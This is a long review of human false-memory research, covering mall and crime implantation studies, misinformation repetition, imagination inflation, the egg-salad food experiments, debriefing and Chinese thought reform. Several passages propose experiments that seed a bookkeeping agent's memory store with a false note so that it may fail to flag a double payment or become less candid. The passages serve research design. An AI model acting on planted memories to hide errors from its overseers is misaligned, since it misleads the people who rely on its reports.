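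About half of the people coded as having false memories described a related real experience, compared with about a fifth of everyone else. Coders may have mistaken real memories for false ones, or people with suitable real memories may find it easier to construct a false one. The data fit both explanations, and the experimenters didn't know enough about what happened in each participant's childhood to distinguish them.

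Wade and colleagues also point out that even a low rate can matter in practice, and Murphy and Greene argue that there is no absolute false memory rate. Both points are reasonable, but they support the existence of implanted memories more than the 35% figure. *Still Lost in the Mall* itself describes the 35% as people who developed "false beliefs or memories", although its coding scheme separates the two. In participants' own answers, belief and memory together came to 66%.

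A third group, Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), doubts that either side's numbers are reliable. In *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, they note that agreement between Andrews and Brewin's coders fell as low as 0.49 on some details, below the 0.60 that Andrews and Brewin were trying to improve on. A new team using either manual might not get the same result. Drouin and colleagues suggest rating the strength of a memory on a scale, because the border between "partial" and "full" has proved hard to draw.

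For most purposes, the 14% based on participants' own answers is the most useful of these figures. It comes from a direct question, asked before participants knew that anything was false, and doesn't depend on a coder interpreting vague answers. But the answer was only a yes or no, and some people may have said yes to be helpful.

### An invented crime

Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) reported a much higher figure, concluding that 70% of students accused of a crime had formed rich false memories of it. Interviewers told each student about an event that had supposedly happened when the student was between 11 and 14. Some were told they had committed a theft or an assault that brought them into contact with the police. Others were told about an emotional event that involved no crime, such as a dog attack. Over three interviews, about a week apart, the interviewers claimed to have extra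 information, left long silences and had the students picture the scene.

Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek recoded the transcripts in 2018. According to Drouin and colleagues, the three objected that the original scheme did not separate people who remembered the crime from people who accepted that it must have happened and then speculated about it or pictured it. Under two schemes that make this distinction, the false-memory rate fell to 26% and 30%. Members of the public who read the transcripts also agreed more with the stricter coding.

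The lower figures are more believable than the original 70% because they are close to the average in other studies. Even by these figures, more than a quarter of the students seemed to remember committing a crime that never happened. The students who believed they were guilty without remembering the crime also matter, because in a police station such a person may be just as likely to confess as someone with a false memory.

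### Who is susceptible, and to what?

Researchers know little about which people are most likely to form false memories. The eight studies that Scoboria and colleagues pooled drew on young adults, mostly female undergraduates, so they can't show how rates vary across a population. Drouin and colleagues list traits that might matter, including suggestibility and tendencies to agree and to fantasise, but they find no evidence of a fixed "false memory trait".

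The event itself matters too, and plausibility is the property that researchers have studied most. In a leading model, which Ira Hyman and Erica Kleinknecht proposed in 1999, plausibility matters because a person must first accept that the event could have happened. The person must then construct an image or a story of it and mistake that construction for a memory, which is a source-monitoring error. Someone who replies that the event must have happened to his brother hasn't accepted that it could have happened to him, so he has no reason to search his memory for more.

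In a 1999 experiment, Pezdek and Hodge suggested two false events to children aged five to seven and nine to twelve: getting lost in a mall and receiving a rectal enema. Szojka and colleagues report that most children remembered neither, but those who did remember something were far more likely to remember getting lost. In an earlier study of adults by Pezdek and others, nobody remembered the enema. Scoboria and colleagues note that a sibling conducted the interviews in that study instead of a trained researcher and may have been less persuasive.

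Unusual or unpleasant events can be plausible too. In one of Hyman's studies, about 25% of 51 students came to report an unusual childhood mishap, such as spilling punch on the bride's parents at a wedding. When Porter and colleagues suggested frightening events to 77 students, including serious animal attacks, 26% produced a complete false memory and another 30% a partial one. Plausibility also varies from person to person and can change. Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that experimenters can make an event seem more plausible to people who at first find it unlikely, and that a sizeable minority of American undergraduates think it plausible that they suffered abuse they do not remember.

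Researchers disagree about how laboratory rates apply to court cases. Szojka and colleagues argue that these rates exaggerate the risk of false accusations, because most children who have not been abused have no mental script for abuse. Wade and colleagues argue that rates in real cases could be higher than in the laboratory, because some people face stronger suggestion for longer. No implantation study can settle this, because the necessary experiment would be unethical.

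### Repeating, believing and remembering

A person can repeat a false story, believe it or remember it, and the evidence shows that one can occur without another. Half of Murphy's participants believed they had been lost but did not remember it. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) describes the reverse, "non-believed memories", in which people vividly recollect an event they no longer think happened. Murphy and colleagues could not have detected these before the debriefing, because they asked about belief only when people said they did not remember. They feared that a further question would arouse suspicion.

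People with stronger false memories do not necessarily believe more strongly that the event happened. In two of the studies that Scoboria and colleagues pooled, 116 people rated their belief from 1 to 8. The average was 4.7, and 28% gave the highest rating. Average belief did not differ reliably between people with robust memories, partial memories and no memories, so an experimenter who measured only memory would have missed many of the strongest believers.

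A person's statement alone is weak evidence that they believe or remember an event. Scoboria and colleagues did not treat "I remember" as proof of a memory, and compared it to "I confess". Asking what a person would be willing to do based on the story gives better evidence. Murphy and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how willing they would be to testify in court that each event had happened. Those who said they remembered the false event, getting lost, gave it 5.3 on average, compared with 7.2 for their true events.

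Experiments on AI agents need the same separation, although the measures used with people do not apply directly. If an experimenter asks the bookkeeping agent what happened on 12 March, it can repeat the seeded note about the director just by reading it, so the answer confirms only that the note reached the model. A test of belief would give the agent a reason to doubt the note, such as a later invoice for the project that the director had supposedly ended. The experimenter would then observe which record the agent relied on when deciding whether to report the double payment.

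Remembering is the hardest part of Scoboria's scheme to apply to an AI agent. Human coders treat added detail and imagery as signs that a person has gone beyond the suggestion and is remembering. A language model can generate any amount of plausible detail about the director's face or the weather that afternoon, whether or not it treats the event as part of its past. The scheme would therefore probably count too many of an agent's reports as "robust" memories. This is an inference from how language models produce text. An experimenter could test it by asking an agent for the same kinds of detail about an event, just after telling it in writing that the event is fictional.

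## How much suggestion does a false memory take?

A typical implantation study combines a story that supposedly came from a relative, repeated interviews, and encouragement to picture the scene. If 30% of people form a false memory, we can't tell which of these mattered or whether half as much suggestion would have been enough. Experiments that vary one factor at a time reveal more about how much suggestion is needed, though most of them test small details or simple actions rather than whole childhood events.

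### Repeating a false detail

In 1996 Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza showed people a short police training film, then asked them questions that contained false details. Some of these details appeared once and others three times. When people were later tested on where each detail had come from, they made more mistakes about the ones that had appeared three times.

In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase…*, O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured how much the extra exposures added. They showed 267 students part of a television drama about a bank robbery, then gave them transcripts of three interviews with supposed witnesses. The transcripts contained some false details, such as the wrong name for the bank, and left out other details as a control. Some students read each false detail in all three interviews. Others read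 each one only once, with the false details either all in one interview or spread across the three. A second experiment, with 268 students, used filmed interviews.

The table gives the gap in accuracy between the control details and the misled ones, in percentage points.

| | One mention, all in one interview | One mention, spread over three interviews | Three mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written interviews | 14 | 15 | 22 |
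| Filmed interviews | 11 | 17 | 19 |

A single mention lowered students' scores by an average of 11 to 17 points, and two more mentions lowered them by only another 2 to 8. This suggests that the effect of repetition starts to level off early, but the evidence comes from only two experiments, and the further 2-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

O'Donnell and colleagues also pooled 19 comparisons from 12 studies and found that repetition strengthened the misinformation effect by 0.38 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.59. Most of the studies compared one mention of a false detail with two or three, so they can't show whether ten mentions would strengthen the effect further, leave it unchanged or weaken it.

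Repetition could weaken the effect because it also makes the suggestion itself easier to remember. When children heard the same false detail several times, they were more likely to say that it came from both the event and the later account, but less likely to attribute it to the event alone. Research on belief has tested a much wider range of repetitions. In experiments where people saw trivia statements up to 27 times, they rated a statement as more truthful the more often they had seen it, but the largest increase came with the second viewing. These experiments measured belief in facts, and repetition may not affect memory for events in the same way.

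Repetition may also have a stronger effect outside the laboratory. The students encountered all three mentions within about 10 to 20 minutes, whereas a real witness may hear the same mistake repeatedly over months. People generally learn better when repetitions are spread out.

### One witness or three?

Three people who independently report a black cap are better evidence than one person who mentions it three times. Many earlier studies could not show whether the number of witnesses affects memory separately from repetition, because each additional witness also repeated the false detail.

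Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) tested the effects of repetition and number of sources separately in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation…*. People watched a video of an electrician stealing from a client's house, then read three reports about it. Cover sheets attributed the reports to either one witness or three, and the false claims appeared in either one report or all three. Repeated claims misled people more, regardless of how many witnesses made them.

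The witnesses were only numbers on a cover sheet, which readers could easily overlook, so O'Donnell and colleagues filmed their second set of interviews with three actresses who differed in voice, mannerisms and hair colour. They expected the number of witnesses to matter this time, but it did not. Across eight comparisons from the two teams, the effect of having more witnesses was −0.01 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.15, so any benefit is probably small.

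The usual explanation is that people judge a claim by how easily it comes to mind, without working out how many people made it. In experiments that O'Donnell and colleagues describe, readers thought an opinion had more support in a group when the same named person repeated it. However, the memory tests in both teams' studies only offered a true and a false answer, without asking where a detail came from. Mitchell and Zaragoza did ask about sources, and found that three exposures misled people more when spread across print, audio and video than when all three used the same medium. Variety may therefore matter when people have to think about where a detail came from, although changing the medium may not have the same effect as changing the witness.

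### Imagining the event

People can also develop false memories by supplying the details themselves. Imagining an event can make a person more confident that it happened, an effect that Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) named "imagination inflation". *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, describes the usual method. People rate how likely it is that various events happened to them as children, such as getting stuck in a tree. They then imagine some of the events they rated unlikely, and later rate the whole list again. The events they did not imagine serve as a control, because very low ratings tend to rise anyway. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (2025), a registered report, found the effect again.

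A higher rating shows a change in belief, but the person may still have no memory of the event. Experiments with simple actions come closer to measuring memory, and the researchers know what each person did. In *Imagination inflation for action events*, Goff and Roediger (1998) read people instructions such as "Break the toothpick". People performed some of the actions, imagined others and only heard the instructions for the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined various actions one, three or five times. Finally, they picked out the actions from the first session and said whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

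The more often people had imagined an action, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it, even if the action had not come up in the first session. *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination* (Thomas and Loftus, 2002) found the same pattern among 210 people, including for odd actions such as sitting on dice.

Imagining an action once can be enough to create a false memory of performing it. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, people walked around a campus performing some actions and imagining others, then took a second walk the next day. Two weeks later, some falsely remembered performing familiar and bizarre actions that they had imagined only once. According to the source-monitoring account, imagining an action again adds to the effect because each repetition can make the mental image more vivid.

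### Photographs

In a 2005 study of 44 people, Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade found that a written description of a childhood hot-air balloon ride produced more false memories than an edited photograph of one. An earlier study had tested only the photograph. In 2002, Wade and colleagues edited childhood photographs of 20 people to show them in a balloon, and over three interviews half of them came to report at least a partial memory of the ride.

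Their explanation is that a photograph restricts what people can imagine. Someone who reads about a balloon ride can picture a balloon, a field and a parent that fit their own childhood, but the doctored photograph shows only one version of the scene. If a detail in the picture seems wrong, the person may also have a reason to reject it.

A genuine photograph can make a false memory more likely even when it does not show the event. In 2004, Stephen Lindsay and colleagues falsely told 45 students that they had once got into trouble for putting slime in a teacher's desk. Students who also received a real photograph of their school class were much more likely to report a false memory. Their published rate of 65% is the highest that Scoboria and colleagues list for healthy young adults. The photograph left the students free to imagine the incident and gave them real faces to put into the scene.

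### Repeated interviews

*Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (Nash, Wade and colleagues, 2016) states that false memories become richer, more compelling and more likely with each interview. Several studies support this. In one, by Hyman, none of the 51 students reported remembering the suggested childhood mishap at the first interview, but 18% did at the second and 25% at the third.

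In both the original mall experiment and its Irish repeat, one fewer person reported a false memory after the interviews than in the earlier booklet. In the original, those who kept the memory came to rate it as clearer. Interviews can therefore make some people's false memories clearer without increasing the number of people who have one.

The interviewer's behavior may explain part of the difference. *Unringing the bell* describes a 2021 study by Aileen Oeberst and colleagues in which people discussed false childhood events in three interviews. For events with minimal suggestion, interviewers built rapport and said that the person's parents had supplied the stories. For events with massive suggestion, they also guided people to imagine the scene, praised any new details and urged them to try harder. Between the first and third interviews, the false-memory rate rose from about 15% to 27%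 with minimal suggestion and from about 25% to 56% with massive suggestion.

This is one of the better comparisons of weaker and stronger suggestion for false memories of whole events, because the same study used both. But it can't show which of the added techniques mattered. The rise between interviews also doesn't isolate the effect of the interviews, because time passed and people may have kept thinking about the events at home. A group that waited just as long but had only one interview would help separate these causes.

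No laboratory study uses nearly as much suggestion as some people encounter in ordinary life. *False memories in forensic psychology* points out that implantation studies use about three interviews, whereas therapists may search for repressed memories over a very large number of sessions.

### What happens when the ingredients are combined?

Scoboria and colleagues pooled 423 interviews and looked for factors that went with higher rates of false memory. One was self-relevant detail, which means something specific to the person, such as the name of a real teacher.

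| Ingredient | False-memory rate with it | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-relevant detail | 39.6% | 24.0% |
| Imagination exercise | 37.3% | 19.0% |
| Photograph showing the event | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Self-relevant detail and imagination, with no such photograph | 46.1% | 26.3% |

They suggest that the parts of the most effective combination reinforce each other. A real teacher's name makes the story more believable and gives people something to search their memory for. The imagination exercise then supplies images, and there is no photograph to contradict them.

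That account is plausible, but the percentages can't prove it, because the 423 people were not randomly assigned to these combinations. Each research team chose its own event, interviewers and procedure. Every study with a doctored photograph used a balloon ride and the same or a similar picture, so the lower rate may be due to the choice of event rather than the photograph.

An invented example shows how large such an error could be. Suppose imagination has no effect, and that half of people form a false memory of trouble with a teacher but only a tenth form one of a balloon ride. If three-quarters of the people who did an imagination exercise had the teacher story and the rest had the balloon story, 40% of them would form a false memory. If only a quarter of the people who didn't do the exercise had the teacher story, 20% of them would. Imagination would then seem to double the rate even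 though it had no effect. The experiments on simple actions give good reason to think that imagination does have an effect, but they can't show how much of the 18-point gap in the table it explains.

The pooled figures also record only whether an ingredient was present, so two guided exercises count the same as one. Even if the confounding is small, the analysis can't show how the rate of false memories changes with the dose. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several amounts of the same ingredient and keep everything else fixed. The experiments that come closest to this go up to three mentions or five imaginings. Within that range, false memories generally become more common as the dose increases, and for repetition the first dose seems to have the largest effect. It is unknown whether they would level off at higher doses.

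### More information or more effort?

Some of these ingredients give people more information, while others make them work harder to remember. Another witness or a photograph adds information, but repeating a claim only makes it more familiar. An imagination exercise relies mostly on the person's own effort. Interviews usually combine information and effort, because the interviewer restates the story and asks the person to keep trying to remember it.

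Repeatedly trying to remember something can cause errors without any further suggestion. In the three experiments in *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember*, people saw some pictures and imagined others, then tried several times to recall them. With each attempt they recalled more, but they also mistook more of the imagined pictures for ones they had seen. These errors were especially common when the earlier attempts had not required them to think about where an item came from.

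In these experiments, three witnesses persuaded people no more than one witness who repeated himself, and a photograph no more than a paragraph, so people do not seem to weigh the information as a careful judge would. Self-relevant details do seem to help create false memories, perhaps because they prompt people to search their memories. No experiment has compared one more mention with one more imagining on a common scale, so the evidence does not show that effort always has a stronger effect than information. Effort probably matters more for whole events than for single details, because someone who remembers a man in a cap only has to add a colour, whereas someone who has never been in a balloon has to construct the entire ride.

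Adding entries to an agent's memory store only gives it more information. The closest equivalent to the effort of imagining would be to have the agent write and save its own fuller account of 12 March, which may or may not affect a model the way imagining affects a person.

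## Do false memories change behaviour, and how long do they last?

In the Irish mall study, people rated how willing they would be to testify about getting lost, but they were not asked to act on the story. Better evidence about behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers told people about an invented childhood experience with a food and later observed what they ate.

### The egg-salad experiment

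In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) asked 180 students at Maastricht University how likely it was that various food-related events had happened to them before they were ten. A week later, each student received a childhood profile that a computer had supposedly worked out from those answers. Every profile said that the student had disliked Brussels sprouts and enjoyed pizza. For 120 students, it also said that they had once got sick after eating egg salad, and the experimenters asked them to elaborate on this. The students then filled in the questionnaires again, and a caterer brought sandwiches as a thank-you. The experimenter who recorded their choices did not know which profile each student had received.

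Geraerts and colleagues left out five students who might really have had the illness. They classed 41 (35%) of the remaining 117 in the egg-salad group as believers, because these students had become more confident that the illness happened and also reported believing or remembering it. Only three of the 41 reported a memory. They classed another 58, who had not become more confident, as non-believers. The other 18 fitted neither definition.

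At the first meal, believers and non-believers ate about the same number of egg-salad sandwiches, and both groups ate fewer than the control group. Geraerts and colleagues suggest that the thought of getting sick on egg salad was enough to put people off it for a while, whether or not they believed the story. Four months later, 153 of the students came to what they thought was an unrelated taste test in another laboratory. This time believers ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than both non-believers (by 0.44 standard deviations) and the control group (by 0.66). The groups ate similar amounts of everything else, and no student guessed that the study was about false memories.

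This is a long-lasting effect for one false line in a profile, but students were not randomly assigned to believe it, and those who already disliked egg salad may have found the story easier to accept. It is safer to compare the control group with everyone who received the suggestion, whether or not they believed it. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes puts that combined group about 0.4 standard deviations below the control group at four months, so the suggestion itself probably had some lasting effect.

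A second experiment also measured eating. In *Suggesting childhood food illness results in reduced eating behavior* (2008), Scoboria, Mazzoni and Jarry told some people that they had probably got sick on spoiled peach yogurt as children. Those people ate less yogurt in a supposedly separate marketing test a week later.

### Belief or memory?

Too few people in any one food study report a memory for researchers to tell whether remembering an event affects them more than just believing it happened. Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015), in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events*, therefore combined the raw data from eight experiments, including the egg-salad one, with a total of 1,369 people. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 8. Higher ratings for liking and intention mean a closer match with the suggestion, so a person told that a food once made them ill scores high if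 they dislike it.

| | People | Belief that it happened | Liking | Intention to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 537 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Received the suggestion, did not believe it | 437 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Believed it without remembering | 336 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Remembered it | 59 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

People who believed the suggestion shifted their preferences, while those who did not believe it stayed close to the control group. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that belief in the event changes preferences and that memory does not. The table supports the claim about belief better than the claim about memory. People with a memory scored 0.6 points higher on liking than people with only a belief, but because there were just 59 of them, the difference could be real or due to chance. The data show that people can change their preferences without remembering the event.

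The analysis also can't rule out that preferences influenced belief. The experiments measured both in the same session, and some didn't record how much people had liked the food beforehand, so the combined model couldn't adjust for earlier preferences.

The average rating of 4.0 is below the middle of the scale, so even "belief" may be too strong a word. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* suggests that such results may show people becoming less sure that an event did not happen. If so, a fairly small loss of certainty can accompany a change in preference.

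Pleasant suggestions worked better than unpleasant ones. Among people told that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it, 48% came to believe this and 13% came to remember it. Among people told that a food had made them sick, the figures were 37% and 5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the claim that someone loved a food is vaguer than the claim that it made them sick, and so harder to contradict. Still, experimenters who seed an agent's memory have a reason to try good experiences as well as bad ones.

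### From food to values

All eight experiments concerned foods (eggs, pickles, ice cream, cookies and asparagus), and none tried to change a moral value. A taste for any of these foods is easy to give up. Someone who values honesty usually has reasons for it, applies it in many situations and may see it as part of who they are. A false memory of honesty going badly would have to outweigh all of that, and the food studies can't be used to estimate how often it would.

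Bernstein and colleagues mention one study that went beyond food. In 2011, Kathy Pezdek and a colleague suggested to high school students that they had had a good experience of public speaking as children. After describing a memory of it, the students gave better speeches. This outcome is more useful than avoiding egg salad, but it concerns the students' performance, not what they valued.

The food results may not apply to other kinds of false memory. Bernstein, Scoboria and colleagues (2017), in *"False Memory" is a linguistic convenience*, tested 360 students and found that those who accepted a false food event were only slightly more likely, if at all, to accept misinformation or misremember word lists.

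If the bookkeeping agent failed to flag a double payment after reading the note about 12 March, the effect would be as narrow as a person avoiding egg salad after reading about egg salad. To show that the note had changed one of the agent's values, an experimenter would need to find it less candid in situations unlike the one in the note, such as telling the treasurer about its own mistakes.

### How long do false memories last?

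False beliefs about food weaken with time but can last for months. In *The persistence of false beliefs* (2008), Cara Laney and colleagues brought people back two weeks after a food suggestion and found that their confidence and its effects had shrunk but not disappeared. The false beliefs were also somewhat weaker than other people's true beliefs about the same events.

The longest test of the misinformation effect covered here lasted a year and a half. According to Scientific American's *How Long Will a Lie Last?*, Bi Zhu and colleagues (2012) showed 342 people slides of two thefts, then gave them written accounts that were wrong about 12 key slides. A thief who hid behind a tree in the slides might hide behind a door in the account. In the memory test, people could choose the tree, the door or something that was in neither, such as a car. Eighteen months later, the researchers showed the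 slides again, stopping before each key slide to ask what came next.

| Answer | First test | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| True detail | 61% | 45% |
| False detail | 31% | 39% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 8% | 16% |

Guessing is a simpler explanation for the rise from 31% to 39% than the one in Scientific American, which takes it as a sign that misinformation can grow stronger with time. If everyone chose one of the three answers in both tests, choices of the detail that nobody had seen or read about doubled, which suggests that people were guessing more. The false detail led that answer by 23 points in both tests, while the true detail's lead over it fell from 53 points to 29. On these figures, the false details held steady as the true ones faded. However, Zhu and colleagues calculated that about half of the false memories survived, the same proportion as for true memories, so many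 of the people who chose a false detail in the second test must have been choosing it for the first time.

False information about real experiences can also last. SADO's *False Memories Study* (2013), a summary by a Michigan public defenders' office, describes research on 249 Dutch soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. Two months after they came home, an interviewer gave them false information about a missile strike on their base. None said at the time that they had experienced the strike, but seven months later 26% said they had.

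Children misled about an injury were much more resistant. Peterson, Parsons and Dean (2004), in *Providing misleading and reinstatement information a year after it happened*, studied children who had been treated in hospital emergency rooms, and gave some of them misleading suggestions a year later. These children repeated only a few of the false details the following week, and almost none seem to have lasted another year. Perhaps the children remembered the injury too well to be misled.

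### Can a false memory be reversed?

*Unringing the bell* reports the results of debriefing participants in the Irish mall study. At the end of the study, the interviewers told all 123 participants that the researchers had made up the story about getting lost, and explained how memory can go wrong and how remembering differs from believing. They then asked people whether they still remembered the event and whether they still believed it had happened. Three days later, 101 of the participants answered the same questions in a survey from a different researcher.

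| | Before the debriefing | Just after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the event | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Believe it happened | 52% | 7% | 8% |

The 52% excludes people who said they remembered the event. If all of them also believed it had happened, belief fell from about 66% to 7% within minutes, whereas memories took days to fade. Of the eight people who still believed it just after the debriefing, four thought their relative was mistaken, and another said it was "the type of thing that would have happened".

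Some people may have changed their answers to be agreeable. In the later survey, 17% said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer during the study. People who were only going along with the interviewer before the debriefing had no false memory for it to remove.

This debriefing told people exactly what was false. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, found that a vaguer one was much less effective. In their second study, 439 students watched a video of a theft. Leading questions suggested to some of them that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief took a camera, when he had taken a wallet. A typical debriefing then told some students that the study had contained false information. A longer one also explained how memory errors happen and identified the camera, but not the red jacket, as false. The table shows how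 many of the students who had accepted each false detail still chose it about a week later.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Longer debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Camera | 76% | 65% | 18% |

In Greenspan and Loftus's study, a debriefing about memory errors barely helped students correct their errors about the jacket, even though it corrected most of their errors about the camera. General warnings worked better in the studies that Blank and Launay pooled, but those warnings came immediately before the test. Greenspan and Loftus's students had a week to forget the debriefing and had already committed to an answer.

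A police interviewer would need a method that works without naming the false event. *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) describes two such methods, which the researchers tried in the study that had compared weaker and stronger suggestion. The 52 participants had discussed two false events and two true ones, all supposedly reported by their parents (University of Portsmouth, 2021). After the third interview, the researchers first reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and asked where each of the four memories had come from. They then explained that repeated requests to remember something can produce a false memory.

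False-memory rates fell from 56% to about 25% among people given strong suggestion, and from 27% to about 15% among those given weaker suggestion. True memories changed much less. A year later, after a full debriefing, only 5% had a false memory.

Belief was harder to shift. *Unringing the bell* reports that, after both techniques, about 60% of people in the strong-suggestion condition still believed the event had happened. Asking people where a memory came from may help them see that they don't really remember the event, but it gives them no reason to think their parents are wrong. The mall debriefing gave people that reason, which would explain why it removed belief faster than memory.

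People may also find it harder to reject a story that seems to come from themselves. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) asked students which of 20 events had happened to them in childhood. A week later, they told each student that he or she had confirmed five of the events. The student had actually denied one of the five, either losing their swimming trunks in a pool or breaking something valuable in a shop. Of 294 students, 18% now reported believing or remembering the event they had denied.

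The next day, about half of the students watched a video about memory errors and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard about and imagined. The training made no difference, as 25.5% of trained students and 25.2% of untrained ones afterwards reported believing or remembering the false event. Bücken and colleagues suggest that the students trusted the story because it appeared to be their own earlier answer, though the training may also have been too easy or too long. Most of these students may also have believed the event had happened without remembering it, and Oeberst's techniques had left many false beliefs in place too.

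This experiment is the most like seeding an agent's memory of the human experiments described so far, because the experimenters showed people a forged record of their own statements. To test whether that makes a false event harder to reject, Bücken and colleagues propose telling some people that an event came from their own answers and others that the same event came from their parents.

### Remembering without believing

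The psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him. He later learned that the nanny had invented the attack, but he could still picture it. Debriefing often produces non-believed memories like this one. Just after the debriefing in the mall study, 13 people still said they remembered getting lost, but nine of them no longer believed it had happened.

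Greenspan and Loftus describe a similar pattern in a study by Henry Otgaar and colleagues (2013), who persuaded people that they had once ridden in a hot-air balloon. After the debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory gave it up. Another 38% stopped believing in the ride but kept some memory of it, and only one person still believed in the ride and remembered it. Children may hold on to false memories more firmly. In an earlier study by Otgaar's team, after debriefing, nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory of choking on candy or being abducted by a UFO.

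In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark and colleagues (2012) used doctored videos to convince people that they had recently performed actions they had not. When the researchers told them about the doctoring a few hours later, their belief in these actions dropped sharply, but many still had mental images that felt like memories.

Belief and memory can separate in this way because they rest on different evidence. Whether people believe an event happened depends largely on how plausible it is and what others tell them, both of which a debriefing changes. The feeling of remembering depends more on sights, sounds and emotions, which a debriefing does not remove. In the mall study, people whose false memories were clearer and easier to recall were more likely to keep them.

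A person can also respond to a correction without changing their mind. In a model by Alan Scoboria and Linda Henkel, people who are told that a memory is false weigh the strength of the memory against the quality of the correction, and the drawbacks of disagreeing against the drawbacks of giving in. They may then abandon the memory, defend it, dismiss the correction or merely say they accept it. Researchers can't easily distinguish this last response, called compliance, from a real change of mind by giving people a questionnaire straight after a debriefing.

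In the egg-salad study, the non-believers also avoided the sandwiches at first, although the effect had largely worn off four months later. This is a reason for some caution about assuming that behaviour follows belief, and that a memory nobody believes would therefore do little harm.

### Corrections that don't fully work

Even information that has nothing to do with people's own past can keep affecting their reasoning after a correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Unringing the bell* describes an experiment in which people read a fictional newspaper account of a fire and still believed arson was the cause after a correction withdrew that claim. Greenspan and Loftus point out that evidence still affects jurors' verdicts after a judge has told them to disregard it.

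One explanation is that people want to know what caused the fire, and a correction that rules out arson leaves them without an answer. This fits the finding, cited by Greenspan and Loftus, that corrections work better when they offer an alternative account. Repeating the correction also helps.

In the sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students articles on questions such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible, and attributed each article either to a source the students trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the trusted sources changed more opinions. Four weeks later that advantage had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Herbert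 Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. People had therefore stopped connecting the message with its source without completely forgetting the source.

Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues reported in 1988 that the effect appeared reliably when people read the message before learning that its source was untrustworthy, but not when they learned this first. A debriefing also comes after the false information, so in principle people could lose track of the correction and start to believe the story again. The implantation studies show little sign of this. Belief among the mall participants barely changed in the three days after their debriefing, and false memories in Oeberst's study continued to decline over the following year. The researchers in both studies had told people outright that the events never happened, which is much harder to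 lose track of than the name of an untrustworthy source at the top of an article.

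## What did thought reform do to its prisoners?

In thought reform in China in the early 1950s, captors pressured prisoners for months or years to change their values as well as their account of the past. Volunteers in memory experiments, by contrast, could go home after each interview, and the strongest pressure on them was encouragement to try harder.

### From "brainwashing" to thought reform

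The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to English readers in September 1950. His article in the *Miami News* claimed that brainwashing tactics were forcing Chinese people into the Communist Party, according to History News Network's *Remembering Brainwashing*. The historian Daniel Pick notes in *The history of brainwashing* that Hunter had worked in wartime intelligence and later with the CIA.

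Hunter was translating *hsi nao* ("wash brain"), a colloquial phrase he had heard from Chinese informants. The official name was *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton translates as "thought reform" in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). The English word "brainwashing" soon lost any precise meaning. Lifton mentions an American woman who came back from Moscow claiming that the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth.

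Thought reform grew out of the Chinese Communist Party's early weakness. Schein (1960) explains in *Brainwashing* that the Party spent the 1930s and 1940s fighting stronger armies and needed food and recruits from people with no reason to support it, so it learned to convert peasants and captured soldiers. In a 1942 speech, Mao Zedong compared correcting a person's errors to removing an appendix, because both aimed to save the patient. After taking power in 1949, the Party organised study groups of about 10 to 12 people in villages, schools, factories and jails. The Party therefore put Western prisoners through a programme it had built for its own citizens.

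### Colleges, prisons and camps

The "revolutionary colleges" trained young Chinese people as Party officials. Some students came for the promise of a bright future, while others had little choice. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956) describes a year of study and physical work that filled every waking hour and cut students off from the rest of society. Students criticised themselves and one another. Now and then one who was doing poorly disappeared, which kept the others afraid. Most reached a crisis of tears and depression, after which some dropped out and the rest took on the group's values. Some students publicly denounced their fathers to show that they had broken with the past.

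Western civilians had a harsher time. The police arrested several hundred missionaries, business people and professionals, and put some of them in cells with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. These cellmates could earn credit towards release by reforming the newcomer. Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process. Many others sat in solitary confinement or went through the study sessions as a daily ritual.

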